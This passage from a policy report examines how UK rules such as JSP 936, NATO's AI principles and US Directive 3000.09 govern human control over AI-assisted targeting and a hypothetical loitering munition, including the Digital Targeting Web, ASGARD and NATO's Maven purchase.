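Critics doubt that the ministry will scrutinise its own systems rigorously while it is hurrying to adopt AI. Drone Wars' *Killing By Code* calls the formula on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness", and a vague rule gives internal reviewers more room to approve what their colleagues want. Drone Wars also notes that ministers have exempted Taskforce RAID, a £100 million effort to speed up AI adoption, from some standard financial and procedural controls, but does not say whether the exemptions extend to JSP 936. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*,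 raises concerns about secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson support investment in military AI but want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry puts it into practice.

The main weakness, as the critics say, is that the army would use the munition, monitor it, decide whether to withdraw it and then write the annual statement about it. Secrecy justifies keeping the munition's logs from the public, but not from an inspector with security clearance. The UK already has the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects the secret work of the intelligence agencies and publishes an annual report. A similar inspector for military AI could ask to see the 12 false labels, find out how long the munition kept flying afterwards, and publish the number of such cases without naming the weapon. But the inspector's office would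 have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the 17 organisations, which are all already short of them.

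## The UK's Digital Targeting Web as a test of the rules

The loitering munition has one project team, which can write down who sets the weapon's limits and who can recall it. The Digital Targeting Web will link sensors, software and weapons across all the armed forces, so choosing a target may involve several systems built by different teams. JSP 936 covers decision-support software, so it applies to much of the web's AI, but it assigns duties to individual projects.

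### From sensor to strike

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) describes three elements of the Digital Targeting Web. Sensors detect a possible threat, "deciders" work out what it is and how to respond, and "effectors" act. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a radar detects a suspected tank and the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms that it is a tank, and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. The example ends without a person ordering the shot. In another example, people at a headquarters confirm a drone attack and order a jet to respond.

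Software will do much of the "decider's" work, although the word suggests a person. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that the web would support decisions by ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. AI would manage the data and "clever people" would supervise, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Barrons prefers the name "digital kill web".

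ASGARD is the army's part of the web. The army tried a prototype in Estonia in May 2025, during a NATO exercise. Drone Wars describes how it worked:

1. Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, carried data between units.
2. Altra, from the German company Helsing, identified targets.
3. A system called PRIISM handled legal review, estimates of civilian harm and the choice of weapon.
4. The weapons included the DART 250, a one-way attack drone with a range of 250 km.

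It is unclear whether lawyers used PRIISM to carry out the legal review or the software did some of it itself. The head of the army, General Sir Roly Walker, said the process used to take hours or even days and now takes "seconds or minutes". A human was in the loop, but The i Paper reported that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed.

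The government announced the web in May 2025 and pledged more than £1 billion for it the following month. The 2026 Defence Investment Plan allocates £1.8 billion up to 2030 and includes an expected £17 billion between 2030 and 2035 for the web and the ministry's wider digital infrastructure. Ministers promised a first version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, told Parliament that the first version would digitise selected targeting processes. In November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* found strong foundations but gaps in putting the ministry's ambitions into practice.

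The number of targets the web is meant to handle is not public. In its August 2026 paper on targeting, RUSI quotes a goal from ministry slides as "XX targets in XX time". Other countries' figures give some idea of the scale. One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, and some reports put US strikes on Iran at nearly 900 in the first 12 hours. According to POST, Ukraine's government said its DELTA system helped it carry out up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

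### Contracts for the "decide" step

In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop software for ASGARD over four years. They belong to a framework, under which the ministry can place orders with approved suppliers, so the list doesn't show what each company will build. Computer Weekly reports that the ministry calls the framework the "primary delivery route for Asgard".

The list includes Anduril and Helsing, along with firms such as BT, Oracle and Deloitte. QinetiQ is on the list too, and it also tests equipment for the ministry. The ministry should make sure that QinetiQ never has to judge its own targeting software.

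The tender concentrates on the "decide" step, between detecting a target and acting against it. It has five parts, or lots, each of which could affect what a human reviewer is able to do:

| Lot | What suppliers provide | Why it matters to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data integration | Ways to check, catalogue and trace data | The reviewer can see how old a record is only if its date survives the transfer |
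| Accelerators | Trained models and automated workflows | Software may choose which targets the reviewer sees, and in what order |
| Applications | Platforms for running and updating software | A correction can reach every headquarters quickly, and so can a new fault |
| Edge storage and computing | Processing close to the sensors, where links are poor | The reviewer may be working from a local copy that is out of date |
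| Services | Training, advice and artificial data | Staff can learn where the software goes wrong, if somebody orders that training |

Drone Wars found figures of £180 million to £216 million for the framework, but in some notices this appears to be the value of each lot, which would make the total about five times as high. None of the lots is for independent assurance. The ministry will have to pay for that separately and write the safeguards into each order.

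### What "human by exception" covers

Judging by its slides, the team behind the web wants to automate much of this process. On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published slides that the ministry had released under freedom of information. They include the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". In August, RUSI had already quoted a similar principle, "automation by default, human by exception", from slides for an industry day in March.

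The difference matters because JSP 936 distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. Letting software choose what to attack is controversial, while automating the transfer of a drone's picture to a headquarters is not.

Neither version of the phrase settles whether the principle covers the decision to attack. The best evidence that it doesn't is in the Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out problems for companies to solve. The ministry describes human operators who validate the AI's recommendations and check them against the rules of engagement. It also says that "humans need to remain in the loop".

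The rest of that requirement is "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means humans assist and something else decides. The drafters almost certainly meant that the AI should assist, since the operators in their own example validate its output. But a supplier has to build what the requirement describes, and this sentence defines the human role.

The ministry therefore probably wants to automate the steps before an attack and keep a person for the attack itself. But the principle in the slides doesn't limit automation to those earlier steps. RUSI also found that people who work in targeting often lack a shared understanding of how the web will change their roles.

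Even under the narrow reading, "human by exception" is risky because the software has to identify the exceptions. Suppose it proposes 240 targets and sends a person the 24 with the lowest confidence scores. If 12 of the 240 are wrong but only four of those are among the 24, the other eight pass through that step without human review. The software is most dangerous when it assigns high confidence to a wrong target, as it might if an old database still lists a school as a barracks. People should also review a random sample of the high-confidence targets.

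Another principle on the slides is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI replies that this misunderstands safeguards, because they add steps that take time and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object.

RUSI is right if the comparison is with having no check at all, but the ministry could reasonably want existing checks to run faster. Software can compare a target with a list of protected sites in a second, while a person might need two minutes. Lawyers can also settle some questions before a war begins. The word "must" is a problem because some checks cannot be made faster without making them worse. For example, waiting 20 minutes for a drone to look at a building constrains tempo, but it may also prevent the killing of many civilians.

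### Taking the human out "when required"

In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister under Keir Starmer, said there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because adversaries would not care about having one (Financial Times, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). He added that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

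Carns insisted that this was consistent with current policy, and he was largely right, since the 2022 formula never required a human in the loop for every attack. But the formula allows the operator to be removed only if other people have set limits that give them meaningful control, and "when required" does not describe any such limits. If a jammed link is enough to meet that condition, an enemy could take the human out of the loop at a time of its choosing by jamming the link.

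The newspaper also reported that some officials want human involvement to be optional. That would change the present policy, which requires human involvement but lets the ministry choose its form.

By February 2026 the government had begun a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, saying they must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". The review could lead to faster permission for test flights, weaker controls on attacks, or both. A company that waits months to test a drone over an empty range has a reasonable complaint, but the delay does not justify weakening controls on attacks, such as by letting the drone pick targets over a town.

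Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer, and Wes Streeting became defence secretary. They inherited the web, its budget and the 2022 policy. Kumaran's October answer to Parliament neither adopted Carns's wording nor rejected it. Until ministers publish something new, the 2022 formula and JSP 936 remain the public position.

### The argument from speed

The military case for the web begins with the size of the enemy. RUSI considers a British brigade having to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger force. One such army has 170 drone crews, and at full strength its headquarters alone could add 40 to 45 targets. Many of these targets move, so if the targeting process takes hours, they will often have left before a shell lands.

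This is a strong argument for moving data faster, but a weaker one for cutting the human check. Suppose a headquarters takes two hours from detection to strike, including eight minutes for a person to check the target. If the web cuts everything else to two minutes, it saves 110 minutes, and the strike comes after ten minutes with the check intact. Cutting the check to one minute would save only seven more.

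By the same calculation, the check takes up about 7% of the time before the web and 80% afterwards. This will put pressure on the reviewer, who then looks like the obstacle. Hiring more reviewers lets a headquarters check more targets at once, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them.

The ministry requires the web to keep working when an enemy disrupts communications, but a drone that has lost its link to jamming cannot receive human approval. Jamming can also mislead a weapon. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. The theory is unproven, but if it is right, the drones lost their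 link when human involvement was most needed.

The case is strongest for saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more weapons than the defenders can handle one at a time. Suppose 60 drones appear 15 km from a base, flying at 180 km/h. They will arrive in five minutes, and an operator who needs 20 seconds for each can deal with only 15 in that time. A commander could sensibly authorise the defences to fire at anything in that sector that matches an attacking drone, provided no friendly or civilian aircraft are there.

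That reasoning doesn't apply to targets that staff use the web to search for. If it finds 60 parked lorries, staff can check the most important ones first. Some lorries may drive away during the checks, which could be serious but is rarely as urgent as a drone about to hit a barracks.

RUSI accepts much of the military case but doubts that faster targeting always helps. An enemy can broadcast false radio signals, so a headquarters that strikes every signal quickly will waste ammunition. Junior units that hit whatever they find may wear an enemy down without defeating it. Some practitioners RUSI interviewed questioned the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, since Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. Their objection is to the law of armed conflict itself, which binds British forces whatever their enemies do. Leonardo, one of the 26 companies, helped to fund RUSI's research,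 which makes RUSI's criticism of the programme more notable.

Drone Wars argues that faster targeting significantly erodes human oversight and will inevitably lead to more civilian casualties. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a headquarters that receives new pictures in ten seconds instead of an hour could use the extra time to check targets more carefully. But the ministry promotes the web for how quickly it can strike, so Drone Wars has good reason to expect that commanders will use the time for more strikes.

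Writing for Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) propose a more drastic remedy in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*. They call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for decisions about life and death. If the UK did this, it would halt the most contentious part of ASGARD, but the army could still share maps, pictures and the positions of its own troops.

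A British halt could last for years without slowing Russia at all. States have given themselves until 2028 just to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and it may not cover software that only recommends targets. The ministry could more easily adopt a narrower rule that forbids attacks based on an AI recommendation alone and requires a second source that the software did not supply.

### Who answers, who checks and who approves

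Public evidence only partly answers the questions that JSP 936 raises about the web:

| Question | What is known | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the web? | Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and the National Armaments Director Group | Which RAISO, if any, answers for the whole |
| Does a person approve each attack? | ASGARD had a human in the loop in 2025 | Whether that would continue in a major war |
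| How long does a person have? | Walker's "seconds or minutes" for the whole process | The minimum time for each target, and the number of reviewers |
| Can investigators reconstruct a decision? | The ministry wants audit trails that nobody can alter | Who outside the chain of command could read them |
| Who approved the risk? | Novel or high-risk uses may need very senior approval | The web's risk ratings and the name of the approver |

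Accountability is difficult because the ministry never intended the web to deliver a single product, which is why RUSI calls it an initiative rather than a project. In a notice for an early industry day, the trade association techUK named Rich Alston as the web's chief product officer, but managing a product is not the same as being accountable for an attack. The ministry plans "lightweight central orchestration", with each part of the armed forces owning its own products.

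Under that arrangement, every part could comply with JSP 936 even if the whole system did not. Suppose a target passes through five pieces of software, each of which introduces a serious error 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, nearly one target in ten will have at least one. Yet each team could report a tolerable 2%, and each team's RAISO could accept it. The ministry should rate the whole path from sensor to weapon as a separate use of AI and name one person responsible for it.

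The hypothetical munition shows how human control can be lost when systems are combined. Suppose the web detects what may be tanks, proposes a search area and recommends the munition in mode B. A commander with only a minute to decide accepts. The munition's paperwork records that a human chose the area and the limits, but software proposed both, and other software will pick the vehicle. The accountability statement for mode B is valid only if the commander had enough time and information to choose a different area.

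The ministry has asked suppliers for some of the right tools, including a way for users to trace information to its source and an auditable record of how people reached a decision. But the requirements set no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of targets per person. At the eight minutes per target used earlier, checking the European general's 3,000 targets a day would take 50 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

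Poor communications could also distort what those reviewers see. When bandwidth is short, the ministry wants the web to send data about imminent threats ahead of less urgent information. This makes sense for missile warnings, but in a planned attack, reviewers might learn immediately that a launcher is behind a building and only later that families are sheltering inside. Designers should give evidence against an attack the same priority as evidence for it.

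Approving a strike is separate from approving the use of the software. RUSI expects authority for most strikes in a major war to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders, because ministers cannot consider hundreds a day. It argues that ministers will have to accept more risk, or at least set more precise limits. Setting more precise limits fits the UK formula better, because control through limits works only if the limits are precise.

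Permission to use the software is less clear. ASGARD contributes to the use of physical force, so at least some of its AI should receive the special attention that JSP 936 gives to weapons. But it is unclear who now approves the most serious risks, and the outside ethics panel that might have raised the question no longer exists. The ministry wants "continuous autonomous reviews" of updates, so that duty holders can judge changes without "long and process driven assurance". Automatic tests are a good way to find faults in software that changes every week, but people have to decide how many civilian deaths are an acceptable risk, and a person should still sign off any change that affects which targets the web proposes.

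Running ASGARD without human oversight is the change that most needs formal approval, but it may require very little new software. If the system can already run this way, as The i Paper reported, a commander under heavy attack could remove human oversight by changing one setting. Under JSP 936 that would be a new mode, with its own analysis of human control and a new risk assessment, and military lawyers would have good grounds to review it again. The ministry could complete that work in peacetime, lock the setting until it has done so, and publish the job title of the person authorised to unlock it.

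## Applying NATO's principles to national and shared systems

British forces expect to fight mostly alongside NATO allies, so the munition may be used alongside armies whose governments have different rules on autonomous weapons. Those governments have all accepted the six principles that NATO adopted in 2021. The principles apply to every kind of AI, from a program that schedules aircraft repairs to a weapon that picks its own target.

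### The six principles

In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, the allies and the alliance's own bodies committed to follow the principles throughout the life of any AI they develop or consider deploying. For the munition, each principle raises a practical question:

| Principle | What the allies committed to | A question for the munition's team |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and, where it applies, human rights law | Did the legal review cover this mode? |
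| Responsibility and accountability | Apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Who answers for a launch in mode B? |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable, and check it at national or NATO level | Can investigators find out which software version picked the vehicle? |
| Reliability | Define each use explicitly, and test safety, security and robustness within it | Do the tests cover snow as well as summer fields? |
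| Governability | Allow suitable interaction between people and machines, and make it possible to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off | Can anyone stop the munition after the link fails? |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to reduce unintended bias in AI and its data | Do the training pictures include lorries in fields? |

The principle on responsibility covers development as well as use, so the judgement can come from the engineer who designs the no-attack strip or the commander who sets the time limit. A person does not have to approve each attack, but the principle rules out a launch for which no person can be held responsible. The sample accountability statement for the munition would meet most of this principle, because it identifies who sets the limits, who decides to attack and who accepted the training images.

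The word "appropriate" leaves each country to decide how much judgement is enough. Britain could require only that a commander choose the area and set a five-minute limit, while another ally could require a person to approve every dive. Both could claim to follow the same principle.

Mode B is harder to reconcile with NATO's governability principle. The allies agreed that AI should allow steps such as disengagement or deactivation when a system shows unintended behaviour. When the link is down, nobody can recall the munition, and the software's automatic abort is the only safeguard left in flight.

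NATO does not specify who or what has to take these steps, or how quickly, so the team could argue that the automatic abort is enough. But if the software has mistaken a lorry for a tank, the abort will trigger only if the camera also detects people nearby. The team could also argue that the army can ground all its other munitions after a bad attack. That would make the fleet governable, but it would not protect the people in the lorry.

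NATO's 2022 plan for autonomous systems confirms that the six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI. The alliance also commits to align with the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that states agreed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those principles require people to retain responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, but they do not set a minimum level of supervision either.

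### The 2024 revision

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, after the rapid spread of generative AI. It kept the six principles and added ways to put them into practice. It wants more standards, assessment templates and review processes, and a network of test centres that can establish whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles. The centres are affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for developing new technology with companies and researchers. NATO also listed accountability in teams of people and machines among the growing problems that deserve its attention, but did not propose a solution.

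One of NATO's more concrete additions is a call for "measurable steps to integrate AI" into the allies' forces, through its process for planning what each ally should contribute. It set no comparable measure for human judgement. A defence ministry might therefore have to report how many of its brigades have targeting software, but not how long its reviewers spend on each target.

No public document has replaced the 2024 strategy. In July 2026 the principles still appeared as an appendix to NIF (2026), the responsible investment strategy of the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a November brief from an Estonian think tank, also treats NATO's AI strategy as the current framework, though it finds that US policy has moved away from many of the concerns behind the strategy.

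### Who has to apply the principles

NATO owns little military equipment, so almost all the weapons in a NATO operation belong to its members. Each member applies the principles to its own weapons, with its own lawyers, testers and approval procedures, so NATO would not rate, test or approve the British munition. The principles are a baseline that leaves existing obligations in place. Britain can be stricter than NATO, but it cannot use the principles to justify ignoring the law of armed conflict or JSP 936.

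NATO's own staff apply the principles to systems that the alliance buys or runs, such as the software in its headquarters. In its 2021 strategy, NATO promises to assess the risks or impacts of AI before deploying it.

The allies set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to turn the principles into practical tools. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or a civil society group. According to NATO's description of the board, project owners periodically assess their own compliance, while the board guides them and collects good practice. The description includes no power for the board to stop a project. NATO also tells the board to avoid "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

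Self-assessment has the same weakness that critics see in the British arrangements, because project owners usually want their projects to go ahead. NATO could reduce the problem by asking a board member from another country to read the assessment of any system that helps to choose targets. The board has one nominee per country, so it could probably do this only for the riskiest projects.

### The certification standard

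The board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI on 7 February 2023, with a deadline of the end of that year (Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard*, 2023). Almost three years after the deadline, there is no public sign that NATO has issued it. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024) lists the alliance's milestones on new technology up to May 2024 but does not include the standard. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the board was still developing it. In March 2026, NATO's web page on the board still said that NATO bodies would have to comply with the standard "once issued".

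NATO staff may have material that outsiders cannot see. Matthew Johnson, who directed responsible AI at the Pentagon, said in late 2024 that his team had developed a toolkit with NATO, based on an American online checklist and matched to NATO's principles. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reports that the NATO version is not public. A toolkit can help a team ask good questions, but a team can't fail it as it could a certification.

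NATO calls the planned certification a "process standard", meaning it will set out how an organisation should work. For the munition, an assessor might check that the team kept its training and verification pictures apart, recorded who accepted them and had a procedure for withdrawing faulty software. The assessor would not necessarily find out how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, so two teams could both pass even if one team's software made ten times as many errors.

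Digital Watch's *NATO to develop AI certification standard* lists governability, traceability and reusability among the standard's main subjects. Reusability presumably means that one organisation can use AI or data that another has developed. That would save money on logistics software, but a recognition model that passed its tests over farmland still needs new tests before anyone uses it over a town.

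NATO bodies will have to comply with the standard, but allies can choose whether to use it, so the munition's team would not need a certificate. It might want one to reassure an ally considering buying the munition. The UK Ministry of Defence expects the board's work to inform Part 2 of JSP 936 and future versions of Part 1, so a practice that is voluntary for allies could become compulsory in Britain.

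### NATO's purchase of Maven

On 25 March 2025, NATO's procurement agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO, Palantir's targeting and planning system. It is a version of the software that American forces use. The purchase took six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Sylvia, an analyst, called that speed "insane by defence standards" in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025). He said defence software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then.

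The system serves Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. It brings together data from older command systems and other companies' software. Its AI, which includes large language models, helps staff combine intelligence, work on targets, plan operations and decide faster.

Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that NATO bought the system without a competition. A spokesperson for the alliance's military headquarters, SHAPE, told her that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. Most of NATO's own testing came after the purchase, as far as public sources show:

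- In April 2025, the NCIA expected staff to start using the system within 30 days.
- In May, staff used it in an exercise for the first time.
- For the second quarter of 2025, NATO planned to demonstrate it at an annual exercise on connecting allied systems, but not to test it officially alongside the others, for technical reasons.
- In August, the officer in charge of introducing Maven at SHAPE said that a forthcoming exercise, Steadfast Duel, would be the command's "first real test" of it, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises.
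- By July 2026, it was fully operational for NATO, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a summary of a Dutch broadcaster's report.

Buying software first and testing it in exercises is defensible in peacetime, because nobody dies if it proposes a bad target in an exercise. The experience of nine countries also had some value, though their data, staff and rules may have differed from NATO's. But NATO has published very little about the results. The NCIA's announcement does not mention whether a person must approve each target, how long that person has, or whether anyone measured how many of the software's mistakes NATO's staff would catch. NATO may have carried out the risk assessment that its strategy requires, but it has not published one.

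Janes quotes a NATO vice admiral, Morley, saying the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do for it. He wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints. NATO should publish at least the constraints about human approval, especially since the American system reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target.

Jessica Dorsey, a university lecturer, finds the system's speed worrying. She gives the example, reported by Kort.news, of attackers hitting 5,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Careful checks would still be possible at that rate with enough reviewers. At eight minutes per target, 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks could check all 5,000 in those four days. The danger is that commanders will use the software's speed without providing enough reviewers, and outsiders can't tell how many NATO has.

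Governability also requires NATO to be able to switch Maven off, and a military user would want to be sure that nobody else can. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports Palantir's claim that neither it nor the US government could disable NATO's system. NATO could check this by running an exercise with every connection to Palantir cut. Even if the system kept working, it would slowly go out of date without Palantir's updates.

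Each ally decides whether to buy Maven for its own forces. The German armed forces do not use it, and in July 2026 the Netherlands was still evaluating it. Poland signed a contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). But an army that has decided against Maven could still receive targets that NATO staff found with it.

### One ally permits mode B and another forbids it

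Suppose a British battlegroup and one from another NATO country (the partner) defend neighbouring areas under a multinational brigade. Britain permits mode B for five-minute searches over open country. The partner forbids its forces to use any weapon that attacks without a person's approval. This is a national caveat, a limit that a country places on its own forces when it lends them to a coalition. In Afghanistan, for example, several countries kept their troops out of the provinces with the heaviest fighting.

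The partner's caveat binds only its own forces, so it does not stop a British crew from launching the munition in mode B. But the two armies depend on each other in ways that make the caveat hard to confine to one side:

| Situation | Problem | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The brigade commander, who must approve mode B, belongs to the partner's army | The commander would be authorising an attack of a kind that the partner forbids | A senior British officer in the brigade headquarters gives the approval |
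| The partner's drone films the search area before launch | The partner may not want its film to support mode B | The governments settle the matter beforehand, or Britain flies its own drone |
| The partner runs short of ammunition and borrows British munitions | A crew could select a mode that its own government forbids | Britain supplies a version with mode B locked |
| The partner's tanks are close to the search area | The munition may attack them | The partner keeps its tanks out until the search is over |

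Whether to share the film is the most awkward of these problems. The partner might withhold it to avoid contributing to the attack, but the film also shows the British commander where the civilians are. Under the targeting directive in the earlier example, the British cannot launch without film less than 15 minutes old, so the partner's refusal would effectively impose its ban on them too. If the British had looser rules, they might launch with older film, and the partner's caveat would then make the attack more dangerous for civilians. As a compromise, the partner could share the positions of civilians but not of enemy tanks.

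The partner's lawyers would also have to consider that a state can be responsible under international law for knowingly helping another state break the law. This gives the partner a reason to ask the British how they use mode B, but not to refuse all help, because mode B attacks can be lawful even though the partner has chosen not to carry them out itself.

The partner's tanks are at risk because some NATO armies still operate Soviet-designed tanks that resemble Russian ones. The software could identify such a tank's type correctly and still attack an ally. In mode A, the operator can check the positions of friendly units before approving a dive. In mode B, the commander has to be confident that no friendly tank will enter the area during the search. A one-kilometre gap beside the partner's area would be too narrow, because a tank moving at 40 km/h would cross it in 90 seconds. The British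 have to tell the partner about each search in advance, and the partner has to pass the order on to its tank crews.

RUSI recommends that allies align their targeting policies, procedures and systems, partly so that two armies don't strike the same target. The brigade should agree these with its partner for mode B before the fighting starts, because an officer who first learns of the partner's caveat when tanks are approaching will have no time to negotiate.

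### Shared targets under JSP 936

Paragraphs 109 to 114 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 cover the exchange of AI with other countries. The ministry describes its five principles as closely aligned with NATO's, but warns that partner countries may develop or use AI in ways incompatible with UK policy. It includes AI outputs, as well as software, among the things partners may share. A list of suspected tanks produced by a partner's recognition software therefore seems to fall under these paragraphs, even if the UK does not run the software itself.

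The RAISO therefore has to check the partner's AI and data against UK policy, as with AI that the ministry buys from abroad. No RAISO could do this for each target during a battle, so it makes sense to assess the partner's system beforehand and accept it for particular purposes. The directive allows local staff to do this on the RAISO's behalf. For example, they might use the partner's list to guide a British drone to a place worth looking at, but not to set the search area for mode B. Targets from Maven Smart System NATO need the same treatment, because an American company built the system.

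This works only if British staff can tell where a target identification came from. Suppose the partner's software gives a vehicle a 60% chance of being a tank, but the shared map shows only a red tank symbol. British software copies the symbol into its own list, and the partner's staff take the British entry as confirmation. Two independent systems that were each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong about the same vehicle in one case in 400, but if one copied the other, both would be wrong in one case in 20.

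Every shared target should therefore come with a record of the sensor, the software version, the confidence score, the time and any human check. It should also carry the supplying nation's limits on its use, such as "not for mode B", in a form that the receiving software can enforce. Otherwise, those limits may be lost as soon as someone forwards the target.

The weaker rule for British AI used by other countries would matter if Britain shared the munition with an ally that allows forty-minute searches near towns. A five-minute search limit that the ally cannot change would protect UK policy better than a written promise.

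Under paragraph 114, British forces always apply the UK's legal and ethical framework to the AI they use abroad, so a foreign commander cannot authorise them to set it aside. The ministry adds that, where practicable, the AI should also fit the laws and ethical standards of the country where the forces are operating. The partner's objection to mode B therefore carries more weight if the battle is on the partner's territory. The word "should" gives the British some room to depart from local laws and standards, but the partner could then withdraw its permission for them to operate there.

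### Common principles without enforcement

NATO's six principles give Britain and its partner a good starting point for these negotiations. Each government can ask the other who is responsible for a weapon, what conditions the tests covered and how to stop the weapon, and both have already accepted that these are fair questions.

Breaking Defense reports that Johnson hoped for a larger benefit. If allies aligned their procedures, one country might be able to accept another's certification of a model without repeating the work. In the earlier example, testing the munition's software in 12 combinations of terrain, light and camouflage took 3,588 trials. Ten countries would need 35,880 trials if each repeated the tests, and sharing one set of results could avoid nine-tenths of them. But an error in those results would then affect all ten armies, so each country should still run a smaller test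 with pictures of its own terrain and civilian vehicles.

The principles also help NATO to recruit companies. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes them as part of an effort to show private firms that the alliance is ethical and trustworthy. They may reassure a software company that has doubts about military work. However, this purpose gives NATO more reason to publicise the principles than to publicise failures to follow them.

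Nobody can force an ally to follow the principles, and the strategies provide for no inspections of national weapons, no penalties and no public record of which allies comply. When NATO was planning its test centres, NATO official van Weel said that principles "need to be verifiable as well", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The centres could provide some of that verification, but only for systems that allies choose to bring to them.

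Compulsory inspections would be hard to introduce, because NATO decides by consensus and every government would have to agree to let others examine its weapons. Countries in a coalition have more leverage over each other. The partner can refuse to connect its drones to a British headquarters until it has seen the munition's error rates, and Britain can demand the same information about the partner's software. Refusing to connect puts much less pressure on an ally that can fight alone than on one that needs the other's data.

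ICDS argues that competition with China has led the United States, the ally best able to fight alone, to put speed first and cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles, but a British team that buys an American recognition model can't rely on that.

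## Taking the same weapon through the US process

If the US Army were developing the munition instead of the British Army, its team would have to follow Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The first version dates from November 2012, and the department now also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, due in early September, but as of early December the latest public version was still the one from January 2023. The team would therefore be designing a weapon under rules that may soon change.

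### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" asks

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's three-page glossary does not include the phrase. Most of the phrase's practical meaning comes from the requirements around it. Operators must be able to see which actions they perform and which the weapon performs, get clear feedback on its status, and have procedures for switching its functions on and off. The service that owns the weapon must certify that operators have been trained to use this judgment.

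The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get input from an operator. When the link is down in mode B, it can't get that input, so it has to break off. The version in the sample accountability statement breaks off when its five minutes run out.

None of this requires a person to approve each attack. The US wording is easier for mode B to satisfy than the British wording. A commander who studies recent footage, picks the area and sets a five-minute limit has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody can influence the munition afterwards. JSP 936 requires meaningful human control over the weapon's operation and effects, which is harder to claim for a munition that nobody can recall.

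Critics have objected to the directive from the start. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense preferred the 2023 version because it clarified the process, but agreed that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### How the directive classifies the two modes

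Mode A fits the department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is one that attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

Mode B does not, because the commander selects only a type of vehicle. The department counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. A weapon that searches for any tank of a listed model is therefore autonomous, however carefully someone wrote the list.

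Some cases fall between the two. The semi-autonomous category includes some homing munitions that need no guidance after launch ("fire and forget") or that lock on to a target only after launch. Their users rely on procedures to make it likely that the weapon's sensor will see only the chosen targets. If a drone has filmed six tanks alone on a road, a commander might launch the munition at them with a one-minute search. At 40 km/h the tanks could move about 670 metres in that time, so a small search area would still contain them and probably little else. The commander could reasonably say that a person had selected those six tanks, but nobody could say that about the targets of a forty-minute search of 25 square kilometres.

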